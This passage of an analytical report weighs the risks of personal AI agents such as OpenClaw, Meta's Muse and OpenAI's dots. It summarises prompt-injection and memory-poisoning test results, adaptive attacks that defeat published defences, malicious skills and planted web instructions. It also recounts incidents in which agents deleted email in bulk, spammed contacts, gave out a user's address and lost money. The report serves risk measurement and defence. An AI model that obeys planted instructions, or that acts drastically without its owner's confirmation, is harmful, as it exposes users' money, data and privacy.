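Most companies without such a set-up refuse to allow personal agents. Lin (2026) writes in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, a post on OpenClaw's own blog, that IT departments in most organizations ban these agents by default, and that organizations want a stronger common standard for security and governance before they allow them. OpenClaw's response is its own control plane, which was still in development in September.

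OpenAI's example is less helpful to a home user than it looks. An employee whose agent misbehaves has colleagues who can read the logs, cancel the credentials and work out what happened. The retired teacher can look at her dot's activity, but she would have to be able to recognise a suspicious entry.

### The comparison with online banking

Defenders of layered protection can point to online banking. Criminals stole about £1.17 billion from British customers through payment fraud in 2024, according to the trade body UK Finance, yet few people think they should give up their banking app. A bank combines a password, a code sent to the customer's phone, transfer limits and software that looks for unusual payments. Each of these sometimes fails. Defenders can argue that people who accept this can also accept an agent protected by several imperfect defences.

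People do not yet accept the risk from AI agents on the same terms, however. Bank customers tolerate fraud partly because someone else usually pays for it. In the United States, federal law limits a customer's loss to $50 if she reports a stolen card or code within two business days of discovering the theft. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom a fraudster tricks into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. These rules give banks a strong financial reason to improve their layers of defence, and outsiders can use the yearly figures to check whether they have.

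An agent could weaken that protection. The American rule generally doesn't cover payments made by someone the customer gave her card or code to. It is unclear whether an agent counts as such a person, but a bank could contest a refund by arguing that the customer had authorized the software that made the payment.

Banking software is also easier to secure. A transfer form has separate boxes for the payee, the amount and the reference, and nothing typed in the reference box can change the payee. The bank adds layers of defence to a system that already separates instructions from data, whereas Meta and OpenAI add them to a model that does not.

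### What a bug bounty shows

Meta opened its previously private Muse bug bounty to everyone on the day Muse launched. It pays up to $300,000 for a valid report, and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. Koebler reports that the top sum is for an escape from the virtual machine. Meta's *Payout guidelines* explain that such figures are maximums, and that reviewers deduct from them at their discretion when something makes a flaw less serious.

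Sums of this size show that Meta takes prompt injection seriously and doesn't regard it as solved. Someone who found an attack on the teacher's $200 card would earn far more by reporting it than by stealing from her alone. But with 2.5 million downloads, a thief who took $200 from one user in a thousand would make $500,000. The programme has produced at least one serious report, of the flaw that Reuters covered in September.

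A bounty can't show how often attacks succeed, because nobody counts the failed attempts. If a month passes without a payout, Muse may be very secure, or the best researchers may have been working on something else. Bounties also pay for security flaws, so someone whose agent paid the wrong bill by mistake would normally have nothing to claim.

### From assertion to finding

A company that calls a risk acceptable should be able to say how large the risk is, what level would be too high and who else has checked. Meta has done something like this for catastrophic risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that the model's use in the Meta AI assistant presents "acceptable levels of residual risks", after tests under a framework the company had set out for the purpose. That conclusion doesn't apply to the teacher's inbox. A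 similar finding for personal accounts might include how many users in every 100,000 lose money or private data each year, and the number at which the company would withdraw a feature.

OpenAI has come closer to publishing failure rates. Its system card for the model behind dots includes results from tests with malicious emails and from long series of tasks, although failure rates in a laboratory don't measure how often users are harmed. Meta promised in October to publish a full report soon with more safety evaluations of Muse Wonder. Meta's staff have also been trying Muse on their own inboxes since early 2026, which Sheasha admits "didn't always work out as planned". Prospective users would learn more from a count of those occasions than from the list of protections. Mathrubhumi mentions that prompt injections occasionally got past the guardrails in tests before launch, but "occasionally"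 could mean one attempt in ten or one in ten thousand.

Outside researchers have tested Muse hard, some through Meta's bounty and others, like Wardle, without an invitation. Check Point has also tested OpenAI's ChatGPT, though it looked at features other than dots. Such researchers seldom publish their failed attacks, so their work reveals weaknesses but gives a poor estimate of how common they are. An outside laboratory could produce a better estimate by trying a fixed set of attacks on both products and reporting every result.

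OpenAI has a section for "misalignment reports and notices" on its research blog, and its November account of managing risk covers incident response and disclosure. Meta had not disclosed the flaw reported through its bounty before The Information, a technology news site, wrote about it. Meta had initially rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest level on its internal scale, according to Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026). Cloud companies often repair such flaws quietly, since users have nothing to install. But users who never hear of repaired flaws will overestimate how well the layers have worked.

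A promise to compensate users would be the most persuasive evidence, because the company would lose money if its defences failed. Stripe's payment service gives Muse users some protection on purchases, including free returns. That helps with an unwanted purchase, but not with $140 sent to a fraudster. Suppose a company promised to repay such losses, and each year one user in 10,000 suffered one, with an average loss of $500. The promise would cost the company five cents per user per year, or $5 if the true rate were one in 100. A company confident in its layers could easily afford five cents, and would have good reason to measure its failures before the cost approached $5.

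### What the Muse flaws imply

NebuSec's November attack on Muse supports both sides. The researchers needed three separate weaknesses, which is much harder than writing a persuasive email, and the damage did not spread beyond one user's machine. In that sense, the layers worked as Meta intended.

For that user, however, the inner layers failed together. Sheasha describes Muse's design as "two isolated security domains on one box", but the two domains share a kernel. When NebuSec took control of the kernel, it gained both the credentials and control of Sentinel, although each was supposed to stay secure if the agent was compromised. This is a common-cause failure, and multiplying the layers' miss rates would not have predicted it. Moving Sentinel and the credentials to a separate machine would make them much less likely to be compromised along with the agent.

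Meta has also had to make urgent repairs to the virtual machines that isolate its agents. Koebler quotes an internal post in which Meta executives describe "a sudden spike" in reported escapes from virtual machines. Engineers began strengthening the system on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, and continued for a "handful of weeks and weekends". They reduced what the agents could reach and restricted the network addresses they could contact. A Meta employee, speaking anonymously, complained of "half-baked protections" and said that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach inevitable. That is one person's account, and Koebler notes that a rush of this kind is not necessarily unusual before a major launch. Meta also found these particular flaws before the public could use the product.

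Escapes matter more than their frequency suggests because every Muse user relies on the same outer wall. A mistaken payment harms one household, and a company can estimate how many to expect next year from this year's total. But a flaw in the wall might harm nobody for years and then expose a great many mailboxes at once. A regulator considering all users together could reasonably reject that risk, even if each user could reasonably accept her own small share of it.

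## How often attacks succeed in tests

Companies that rely on layers of imperfect protection usually measure how often those layers fail by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's aim. In tests that Anthropic published in July and September 2026, the rate for a single model, Claude Opus 5, ranged from 0% to 91% across tests with different tasks, attackers and protections around the model. The rate is therefore not a property of the model alone, though people often quote it that way.

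### How testers arrive at a rate

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, gets many of its attacks from public competitions. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, trying to hijack an agent without its user noticing. Some of the attacks on each model succeeded. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper on the results (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), as did staff of the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. The competition was therefore not fully independent of the companies whose models it tested.

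Gray Swan keeps attacks that worked on several models and reuses them as a fixed set. Testing a new model this way takes little work, and the attacks are stronger than a typical scammer's first draft, but they aren't tailored to the new model. A program can also write attacks and adapt them to the model's responses, as Gray Swan's tool Shade does.

Results also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. In July, Anthropic gave Shade 200 tries at each of 40 coding tasks. Against Opus 5, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 tasks, or about a third. Because these figures give such different impressions, a company or a critic could quote whichever suits its case.

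Testers also decide what counts as a successful attack. If an agent asks its user to confirm a suspicious payment, most testers would call that a successful defence, although a hurried user might approve it. Finally, testers decide which attacks to count. Anthropic calculates the attack success rate for its browser extension as a share of the attacks the model encountered, so a malicious page that the agent never opened does not lower the rate.

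### "Your Agent, Their Asset"

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, April 2026) tested OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to a live Gmail account and the payment service Stripe, whereas many tests of agents use simulated mailboxes. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation, and they looked for outside evidence, such as an email arriving at the attacker's address. They controlled every recipient and used Stripe's test mode, so nobody lost money.

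The researchers chose 12 harmful outcomes. Half were leaks of data such as a passport scan or a psychiatric evaluation. The others were damaging actions such as refunding every recent customer or permanently deleting email. For each outcome, they tried to poison one part of what the agent stores: its memory (which they call "knowledge"), the files that describe its owner and its own rules ("identity"), or its skills ("capability"). They then made a request that would trigger the harm, usually in a new session.

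In one case, testers had the agent record a false memory that its owner regularly issued refunds in batches. When they later asked for "the usual refund pass", the agent refunded customers without checking. Without the false memory, it had asked for confirmation.

Each model went through 88 cases, 12 with nothing planted and 76 with something planted, and the researchers repeated the whole set five times. The average success rates were:

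| Part poisoned | Average | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **24.6%** | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Memory | **74.4%** | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Identity files | **64.3%** | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Skills | **68.3%** | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

The 64–74% range comes from tests that gave the attacker a favorable starting position. The researchers sent their prompts over Telegram, one of the channels through which OpenClaw takes instructions from its owner, so the memory and identity attacks assume that the attacker can already message the agent much as its owner does. Someone who can only email the user must first get the agent to treat a stranger's text as worth remembering, a step these tests leave out. The skill attacks assume that the user has installed a harmful skill, which is more plausible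 because ClawHub has carried hundreds of malicious ones.

The averages for memory and identity are slightly too low for an attacker who does start from that position, because they include attempts in which the agent refused to store the planted text. Once the text was in place, the harmful action followed about 80% of the time for both.

The 24.6% baseline mainly shows how often the agent did something drastic on request without checking, since nobody had tampered with it in those cases. That is a real danger, but the figure does not measure the chance that an attack in a stranger's email will succeed.

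Better models were more resistant to some attacks but not to others. Opus 4.6 acted on harmful text in a skill's description in 3.3% of runs, but it ran harmful scripts every time. Most of the models didn't read scripts before running them, so resistance to planted text couldn't protect them from harmful code. GPT-5.4 sometimes read scripts first, and it ran harmful ones in 77.1% of runs.

The defences Wang and colleagues tried also varied in how well they worked. One, a security skill with a checklist, told the agent to trace each important action to a clear instruction from its owner. On Sonnet 4.5 it cut the success rate of memory attacks from 89.2% to 17.5%, but skill attacks still worked 63.8% of the time. The checklist had to be loaded at the start of each session. When the researchers installed it without loading it, memory attacks succeeded 71.7% of the time, so a user could easily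 install the skill and think she was protected.

Another defence was an instruction to the agent to get approval before changing its memory or identity files. Planted text then got into those files 5% of the time on average, down from 87%, but the success rate of legitimate updates also fell, from 100% to about 6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot both learn freely and stay safe. That may be too pessimistic, since an owner who was present could have approved the legitimate updates.

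Other tests of OpenClaw have given equally bad results. Zheng and colleagues cite one in which OpenClaw's defences stopped 17% of attacks on average across 47 scenarios. In another, attacks that planted a lasting backdoor in several steps succeeded 95.5% of the time, even against models that strongly resisted a single malicious message.

### Results for more recent models

Companies have replaced all four models in that study. The best sources of newer figures are system cards, the reports companies publish when they release a model. Anthropic's July card for Opus 5 and September card for Claude Fable 5.1 both include Gray Swan's results for competitors' models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own August figures for GPT-5.6.

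In the table, "misuse filters" are Anthropic's classifiers for hacking and biology requests, which can pass a request to an older model. "Probes" inspect incoming text for planted instructions. Auto mode combines probes with a check on outgoing actions.

| Model | Test (2026) | Protections | Success per attempt | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan fixed set, September | Public version | – | 9.2% in 15 tries |
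| Muse Spark | Gray Swan fixed set, July | Public version | – | 16.5% in 15 tries |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan fixed set, July | Public version | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 tries |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of planted instructions, August | – | 3.77% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan fixed set, July | None added | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 tries |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan fixed set, September | Misuse filters | 0.4% | 4.8% in 15 tries |
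| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan fixed set, September | Misuse filters | 0.1% | 1.0% in 15 tries |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser tasks, July | None added | 3.70% | 8.5% of tasks in 10 tries |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser tasks, July | Auto mode | 0% | 0% of tasks in 10 tries |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, older Shade, September | Misuse filters | 2.68% | 68% of tasks in 200 tries |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, stronger Shade, September | Misuse filters | 90.93% | 100% of tasks in 200 tries |
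| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, stronger Shade, September | Misuse filters and probes | 18.21% | 100% of tasks in 200 tries |

Only rows from the same test can be compared. Opus 5's rate on the Gray Swan set more than doubled between July and September, most likely because Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. OpenAI's tests and Gray Swan's rank the three versions of GPT-5.6 in opposite orders. Luna did best in OpenAI's tests, at 2.94%, and worst in Gray Swan's, where 43.9% of attackers would get through within 15 tries.

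The comparison between companies favours Anthropic, which published it. However, Gray Swan ran the tests, and it tested the Claude models without the probes that protect them in many products, while competitors' models may have had similar protections switched on. Gray Swan's attacks also work best on the models that contestants originally targeted. Anthropic warned in July that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro was not comparable for this reason, and by September it had dropped such models from the chart.

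Competitors' system cards contain less data to compare with these results. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 did not show how attack success rates changed over repeated attempts.

Attack success also depends on the type of task. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when it operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, as an agent might do to pay bills on a supplier's website. Within 15 tries, 4.1% of attackers succeeded in this setting, compared with 0.3% in coding and none when the model used tools directly.

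These models are no longer the newest. OpenAI's dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which came after GPT-5.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. By November, Mowshowitz was reviewing the next Claude models in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

A developer who knows which attacks are in a test can build a defence that stops exactly those, so the results can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Some were designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop users who try to make a model misbehave. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but when the team adapted its attacks to each defence, most of the rates rose above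 90%.

The automated attacks ran in a loop in which a program proposed wording, scored the results, and used the most promising versions to write the next batch. One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. Fixed attacks beat defences of this kind as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Repeating the request did not help because the adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a step the user's task required.

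Training models on known attacks did no better. The attack success rate against a model that Meta's researchers had trained to resist injection rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters tested failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71%. In a competition, more than 500 human participants collectively found a way past every defence they faced. On a subset of the tasks, they collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

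Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and sometimes let them see a filter's confidence score, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not what resources a criminal would need to break it. They accept that filters are useful against opportunistic attacks, which are probably the kind most users would face.

Models have improved since then, even on unchanged tests. Without added safeguards, browser attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5. With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 tasks, a result The Decoder covered under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

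That headline overstated the result. Even if the 129 tasks were a random sample of everything people do in a browser, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. Anthropic also explained in September that its browser test reuses attacks first developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. Rehberger's attack also got past auto mode, though in Anthropic's coding agent.

The coding results are the clearest evidence that the lesson of 2025 still holds. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 tasks. The success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. Anthropic calls this a "highly permissive threat model" because the attacker had practised on the test tasks. Probes reduced the rate to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every task.

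The same test showed that Anthropic's misuse filters can make an agent easier to attack. When the filters flag a request as possible hacking, they pass it to the older Opus 4.8, which is easier to fool. The stronger Shade succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1, but every success came from a reply by Opus 4.8, and none from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic is working on the problem, but for now a user who chooses an agent because its new model resists attacks may sometimes get only the older model's weaker protection.

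### What happens over many attempts

A low success rate per attempt can still produce a high chance of success over many attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 0.1% per attempt, it is about 10%.

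Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some tasks and set-ups are much easier to attack than others. If one agent in 100 always obeys a certain message and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%, but sending the message 100 times to one randomly chosen agent still has only a 1% chance of working. The formula overestimates the chance of success whenever that chance varies between targets in this way and the attacker doesn't learn from earlier attempts.

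According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%. In the July test of Opus 5 on computer tasks, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Independent attempts at that rate would have produced at least one success in about nine scenarios.

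Learning from failed attempts, by contrast, raises an attacker's overall chance of success. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding on each of the first 50 attempts, but learns enough from those failures to triple that chance for the next 50. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then about 87%, compared with 63% without learning. The gap between the two versions of Shade suggests that practice can have a much larger effect than this.

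An attacker may also never get 100 attempts. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. A mail provider might well block someone who sends 100 strange messages to one inbox. These obstacles are weaker for a consumer product than for a company's private system, because anyone can subscribe to the same agent, practise on their own account unseen by the victim, and send only the version that worked. The attacker would still have to guess what is in the victim's mailbox and which permissions she has granted.

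### What one user can take from the figures

The most useful row depends on who might attack. The retired teacher with a mailbox of bills is most likely to receive an attack that a criminal has sent to thousands of people. The closest match for her is the success rate for a single attempt from a fixed set of attacks, though it may be too high because Gray Swan chose attacks that had already worked on several models. The tests with adaptive attackers are more relevant to the solicitor, because somebody might spend weeks trying to get the papers he holds. In those tests, even the better-protected models failed at least once in most tasks.

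Both can use the figures to choose between models if the results come from the same test. The figures also give them a reason to leave protections such as auto mode on. But a model's attack success rate is weaker evidence about a finished product, because Muse and dots add checks and connect to accounts that these tests didn't cover.

Neither of them can turn a success rate into a yearly chance of harm without knowing how many attacks will reach their agent each year. If the teacher's agent received one attack a month and each had a 0.1% chance of working, her risk would be about 1.2% a year. If it received one every ten years, with the same success rate, her risk would be about 0.01% a year.

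The rates also leave out forged bills. An agent could resist every attack in Gray Swan's set and still pay a fraudster.

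## How often people have been attacked or harmed

Evidence of attacks and harm outside the laboratory covers four things: systems an attacker could reach, attempted attacks, successful attacks, and confirmed losses. The numbers range from tens of thousands of reachable systems to a handful of known losses, and published accounts often present a figure for one as a figure for another.

### Exposed systems

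OpenClaw's developers tell owners to use an encrypted tunnel to reach it from another computer, but some owners put its control panel directly on the public internet. Scanning companies can recognize these panels by their page title. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) reports 21,639 of them on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier.

Later scans found more exposed OpenClaw instances. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, counted over 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. The security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, and then more than 135,000, according to the headline *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. Censys counted 63,070 on 31 March, according to longform.social (2026), which attributes the gap to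 differences in date and method. For instance, a count that runs for two weeks may include one computer twice if its internet address changes.

These scans don't measure how many systems attackers broke into. Censys found that most of the panels required a token before showing anything, so they were open to the internet in the same sense as a bank's login page. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of its 40,214 instances, or 1.4%, to earlier breach activity, but that doesn't establish that anyone got in through OpenClaw.

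Commenters in the Hacker News thread about CVE-2026-33579 said that 63% of 135,000 installations required no login, which puzzled readers. The figures probably came from SecurityScorecard, but the company had described 63% of the deployments it observed as "vulnerable", not as requiring no login, and its count at the time was about 40,000.

Exposure isn't necessary for an attack either. The one-click flaw in early versions of OpenClaw worked on computers that no scan could detect. None of these figures covers Muse or dots, which run in their makers' clouds.

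Attackers look for exposed agents. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) describes a honeypot (a decoy computer that records what intruders try) that logged 52 requests mentioning OpenClaw or other AI tools between 10 March and 13 April, about three every two days. The cryptocurrency news site Rekt reports that the investor Shruti Gandhi counted 7,922 attacks in one weekend after using OpenClaw. Automated programs constantly test computers across the internet for weaknesses, so a count that includes every such test will be large whether or not the computer runs an agent.

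### Malicious skills

The best-known figures for attempted attacks come from the security company Koi, which examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and reported on 1 February that 341 were malicious. An update to Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) raised the total to 824 by 16 February. ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills by then, so the malicious share fell from about 12% to under 8%.

Other firms looking at the same marketplace in the same weeks got very different results. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the security company Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, including 677 published by a single account. Bitdefender found that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, or about 2%.

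Most of these skills were near copies of one another. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public marketplaces and sharing sites and found that two accounts had published 81% of them. Nearly 87% did the same thing, mostly as part of one campaign to steal cryptocurrency. The typical skill instructed the agent to first install a supposedly required program, which was malware. Users choosing a skill faced hundreds of malicious ones, but far fewer criminals were responsible for them than the totals suggest.

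Automated scanners produce much higher figures. As of March, ClawHub's own scanners had flagged 46.8% of its skills as suspicious. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,887 cases from several sources in which a scanner had flagged a skill, and compared each skill with the software project it belonged to. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That figure is probably too low for ClawHub, because many of its skills have no public project to compare with, and a careful criminal could build a convincing one. But it is good evidence that most flags are false alarms.

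ClawHub started screening skills after the February reports. Unit 42 (2026), Palo Alto Networks' research team, then looked for malicious skills that had got past the screening between February and May, and found five. One hid its malware in a file padded to 22 megabytes, because many scanners skip very large files. ClawHub deleted all five. The drop from 824 to five suggests that a user browsing ClawHub in May was much less likely to come across a malicious skill than one browsing in early February. It doesn't show how far attempts declined, because Unit 42 counted only what the screening had missed.

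A malicious skill does no harm until someone installs it, and nobody has published a reliable count of installations. Download figures are unreliable because the attackers inflated them to make their skills look popular.

### Planted instructions on web pages

The most useful field measurement of prompt injection would be attack prevalence, the share of the outside content an agent reads that carries a real attack. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) come closest to measuring this in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive of the public web for 3,963 typical phrases, then checked the matches by hand or in groups. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

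Few of these instructions were attacks on the reader. Site owners had written about 81% of them, often to confuse or detect the AI programs that copy their pages. The most common wording was an instruction to return random numbers. Site visitors, such as forum commenters, had left only 220, on 127 pages. These visitors most resemble a stranger trying to hijack someone's agent, although criminals can also run their own sites. When Khodayari and colleagues tried the instructions on 13 models, the most susceptible one followed them at most 8% of the time.

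Google searched the same archive and reported similar results in April. Most of what it found was pranks, attempts to keep AI programs away, and businesses trying to get assistants to recommend them. A few pages tried to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and Google thought most were experiments or jokes. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish page counts, so the increase could be only a small number of pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) adds that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint thought that wording shared between sites suggested organized tools.

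Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March, has a more alarmed tone and describes such attacks as "actively weaponized". It reports a fraudulent advertisement with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, followed by twelve other examples. One is hidden text telling an agent to send $5,000 to a stranger's payment account, and another tells the agent to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 had little information about which examples worked, so it rated them by what the attackers wanted. An instruction to delete an agent's database is therefore "critical" even if no agent has ever obeyed it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which the advertising trick had fooled a working system.

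All three studies covered the web, but the retired teacher's agent mostly reads email. Nobody has published a comparable figure for inboxes, where an attacker can choose the victim and doesn't have to wait for an agent to visit.

### What Check Point counted

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) records a fivefold rise in detections of long malicious texts between March and May 2026, while detections of short ones stayed broadly stable. People quote this as a fivefold rise in prompt injection overall, to nearly 1% of all prompts.

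Length matters to Check Point because planted instructions tend to arrive inside long material such as web pages and documents. The rise is consistent with prompt injection becoming a practical threat, as Check Point says, but the company did not establish how many of the long texts were planted by outsiders. Some could be users' own attempts to get round a model's rules. The summary on Check Point Research's website refers to nearly 1% "of observed prompts", but the chart in the full report plots a median detection rate, which may differ from the share of all prompts. The prompts also came from systems that Check Point monitors, which may not resemble a household's agent.

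A filter's detections can also be wrong. Suppose one long text in 10,000 contains a real attack, and the filter catches every attack but wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless texts. About 98% of its alerts would then be false. Check Point doesn't give its filter's error rate, but false alarms are a known problem in this kind of work. Khodayari and colleagues rejected 57% of the matches from their web archive, many of them in articles and tutorials about prompt injection.

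The two measurements lead to very different forecasts for the teacher. If her agent read 100 random web pages a day, at the rate Khodayari and colleagues found it would meet a planted instruction about once every three and a half years, and that instruction would probably be a site owner's prank. At a rate of 1%, it would meet one every day. The web figure is the better guide to ordinary browsing, since people checked what they were counting. It is probably too low, because the search missed any attack that used unfamiliar words, and agents don't visit pages at random.

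### Attacks that succeeded

The clearest large case affected users of Cline, an AI coding tool. On 28 January an attacker put an instruction in the title of a bug report, and an AI program that sorted Cline's reports read and followed it. Krebs on Security explains that the attacker then used several other weaknesses to slip a package into an official update. The update installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of computers whose owners had not asked for it. This prompt injection was real and damaging, but it hijacked a software company's automated workflow, and the people affected were not using a personal agent at the time. Krebs on Security doesn't report that the attacker went on to use the unwanted agents.

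A smaller case did involve someone's own agent. VPN Central's *Infostealer Malware Targets OpenClaw AI Secrets First Time* (2026) reports that in February the security company Hudson Rock found a live infection in which ordinary malware had copied a victim's OpenClaw settings, including keys and tokens. The files were unencrypted, so the malware could copy them without having to fool the agent. Whoever received the keys could have impersonated the agent or opened the accounts it used.

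The flaws that Wardle and NebuSec disclosed in Muse belong in a separate category, since both were demonstrations by researchers.

### Losses

The largest reported loss, $450,000, apparently did not involve an attack. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, an OpenClaw owner who writes as pashpashpash says he kept his agent away from money for weeks, then got bored and gave it a Twitter account and a wallet with $50,000. He says the loss "wasn't an exploit or a prompt injection", but that leaves open whether someone persuaded the agent by ordinary means. The reported loss is nine times his deposit, so most of it can't have been money he put in. The figure rests on his own account, though cryptocurrency transfers are usually public and others could check it.

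Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes how Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave OpenClaw access to iMessage. The agent then sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts. Boyd did not mention losing any money.

With the inbox deletion at Meta and the Muse user whose address went to a stranger, that makes six documented cases:

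| Who was affected | What happened | Attacker involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of thousands of computers running Cline | A tampered update installed OpenClaw | Yes |
| An unnamed OpenClaw owner | Malware copied keys and tokens | Yes |
| pashpashpash | The agent lost $450,000 | No exploit or injection, by his account |
| Chris Boyd | The agent sent over 500 unwanted messages | None reported |
| Meta's director of AI safety | The agent deleted email in bulk | No |
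| A Muse user selling a keyboard | The agent gave out his home address | No |

These are examples, not a complete count. Only one includes a sum of money, and two involved attackers. They don't show that accidents are twice as common as attacks, because people notice at once when an agent sends 500 messages, while thieves have good reason to avoid notice.

### Why the true number could be higher

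Someone whose agent leaks a password in March may find a strange charge on her card in June and have no reason to connect the two. Her bank will record the charge as card fraud. The harm from one of the five skills that Unit 42 found would have been even harder to notice. The skill posed as a financial adviser and steered users to products that paid its author a commission, so a victim would have opened a slightly worse account.

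Private users also have no general duty to report incidents, whereas a company that loses its customers' data often must tell a regulator. If something goes wrong for a person running OpenClaw at home, no company sees it, and some people may be too embarrassed to mention it. The best-known cases involve engineers and a safety director, who could recognize what had happened and had an audience for their accounts.

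A low number of known victims is therefore compatible with a wide range of risks. Muse had 2.5 million downloads within two weeks of its launch. If one user in 10,000 lost money through it each year, there would have been about 60 victims by early December, and 60 people who each lost $200 could easily escape notice. At one in 100, there would have been about 6,000. Banks and reporters would very likely have noticed that many visible losses, so the yearly rate of noticeable losses is probably well below one in 100. Silent copying of private mail could be more common without anyone knowing.

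### Why published totals could be too high

Companies that sell protection produced most of the counts, and a count repeated in different sources can look like several independent ones. IMDA's guide and *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) both report 824 malicious skills, but they took the figure from Koi. IMDA notes that Koi is a subsidiary of Palo Alto Networks, so Koi's findings and those of Palo Alto's Unit 42 come from one corporate group.

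Incident databases can make it harder to tell how often people have been harmed. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI and summarizes it with AI. Its entry *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026) treats more than 1,800 exposed installations as a harm that had already happened. Another, *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), combines deleted emails, a software flaw and malicious skills in a single incident. A third, *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data* (2026), covers the infection that Hudson Rock found, but its summary omits that the report concerned one victim. Counting entries would mean counting news stories and giving a story about a flaw the same weight as one about a theft.

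Some losses involve only an agent's name. When Steinberger renamed his project in January, fraudsters took over his old account names and promoted a fake cryptocurrency called $CLAWD. Its market value passed $16 million, then fell below $800,000 after he disowned it. People lost money, but not because of anything OpenClaw did, and the fall in market value isn't the amount they lost.

### What would settle the matter

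Meta and OpenAI could answer much of the question by publishing figures from their own records for active users, confirmed incidents and money lost, with attacks and mistakes counted separately. Mail providers could measure how common attacks are in email, where they matter most to the teacher, by checking a random sample of messages for planted instructions and reporting how many were real attacks. Banks and police could start asking fraud victims whether an agent had access to the account.

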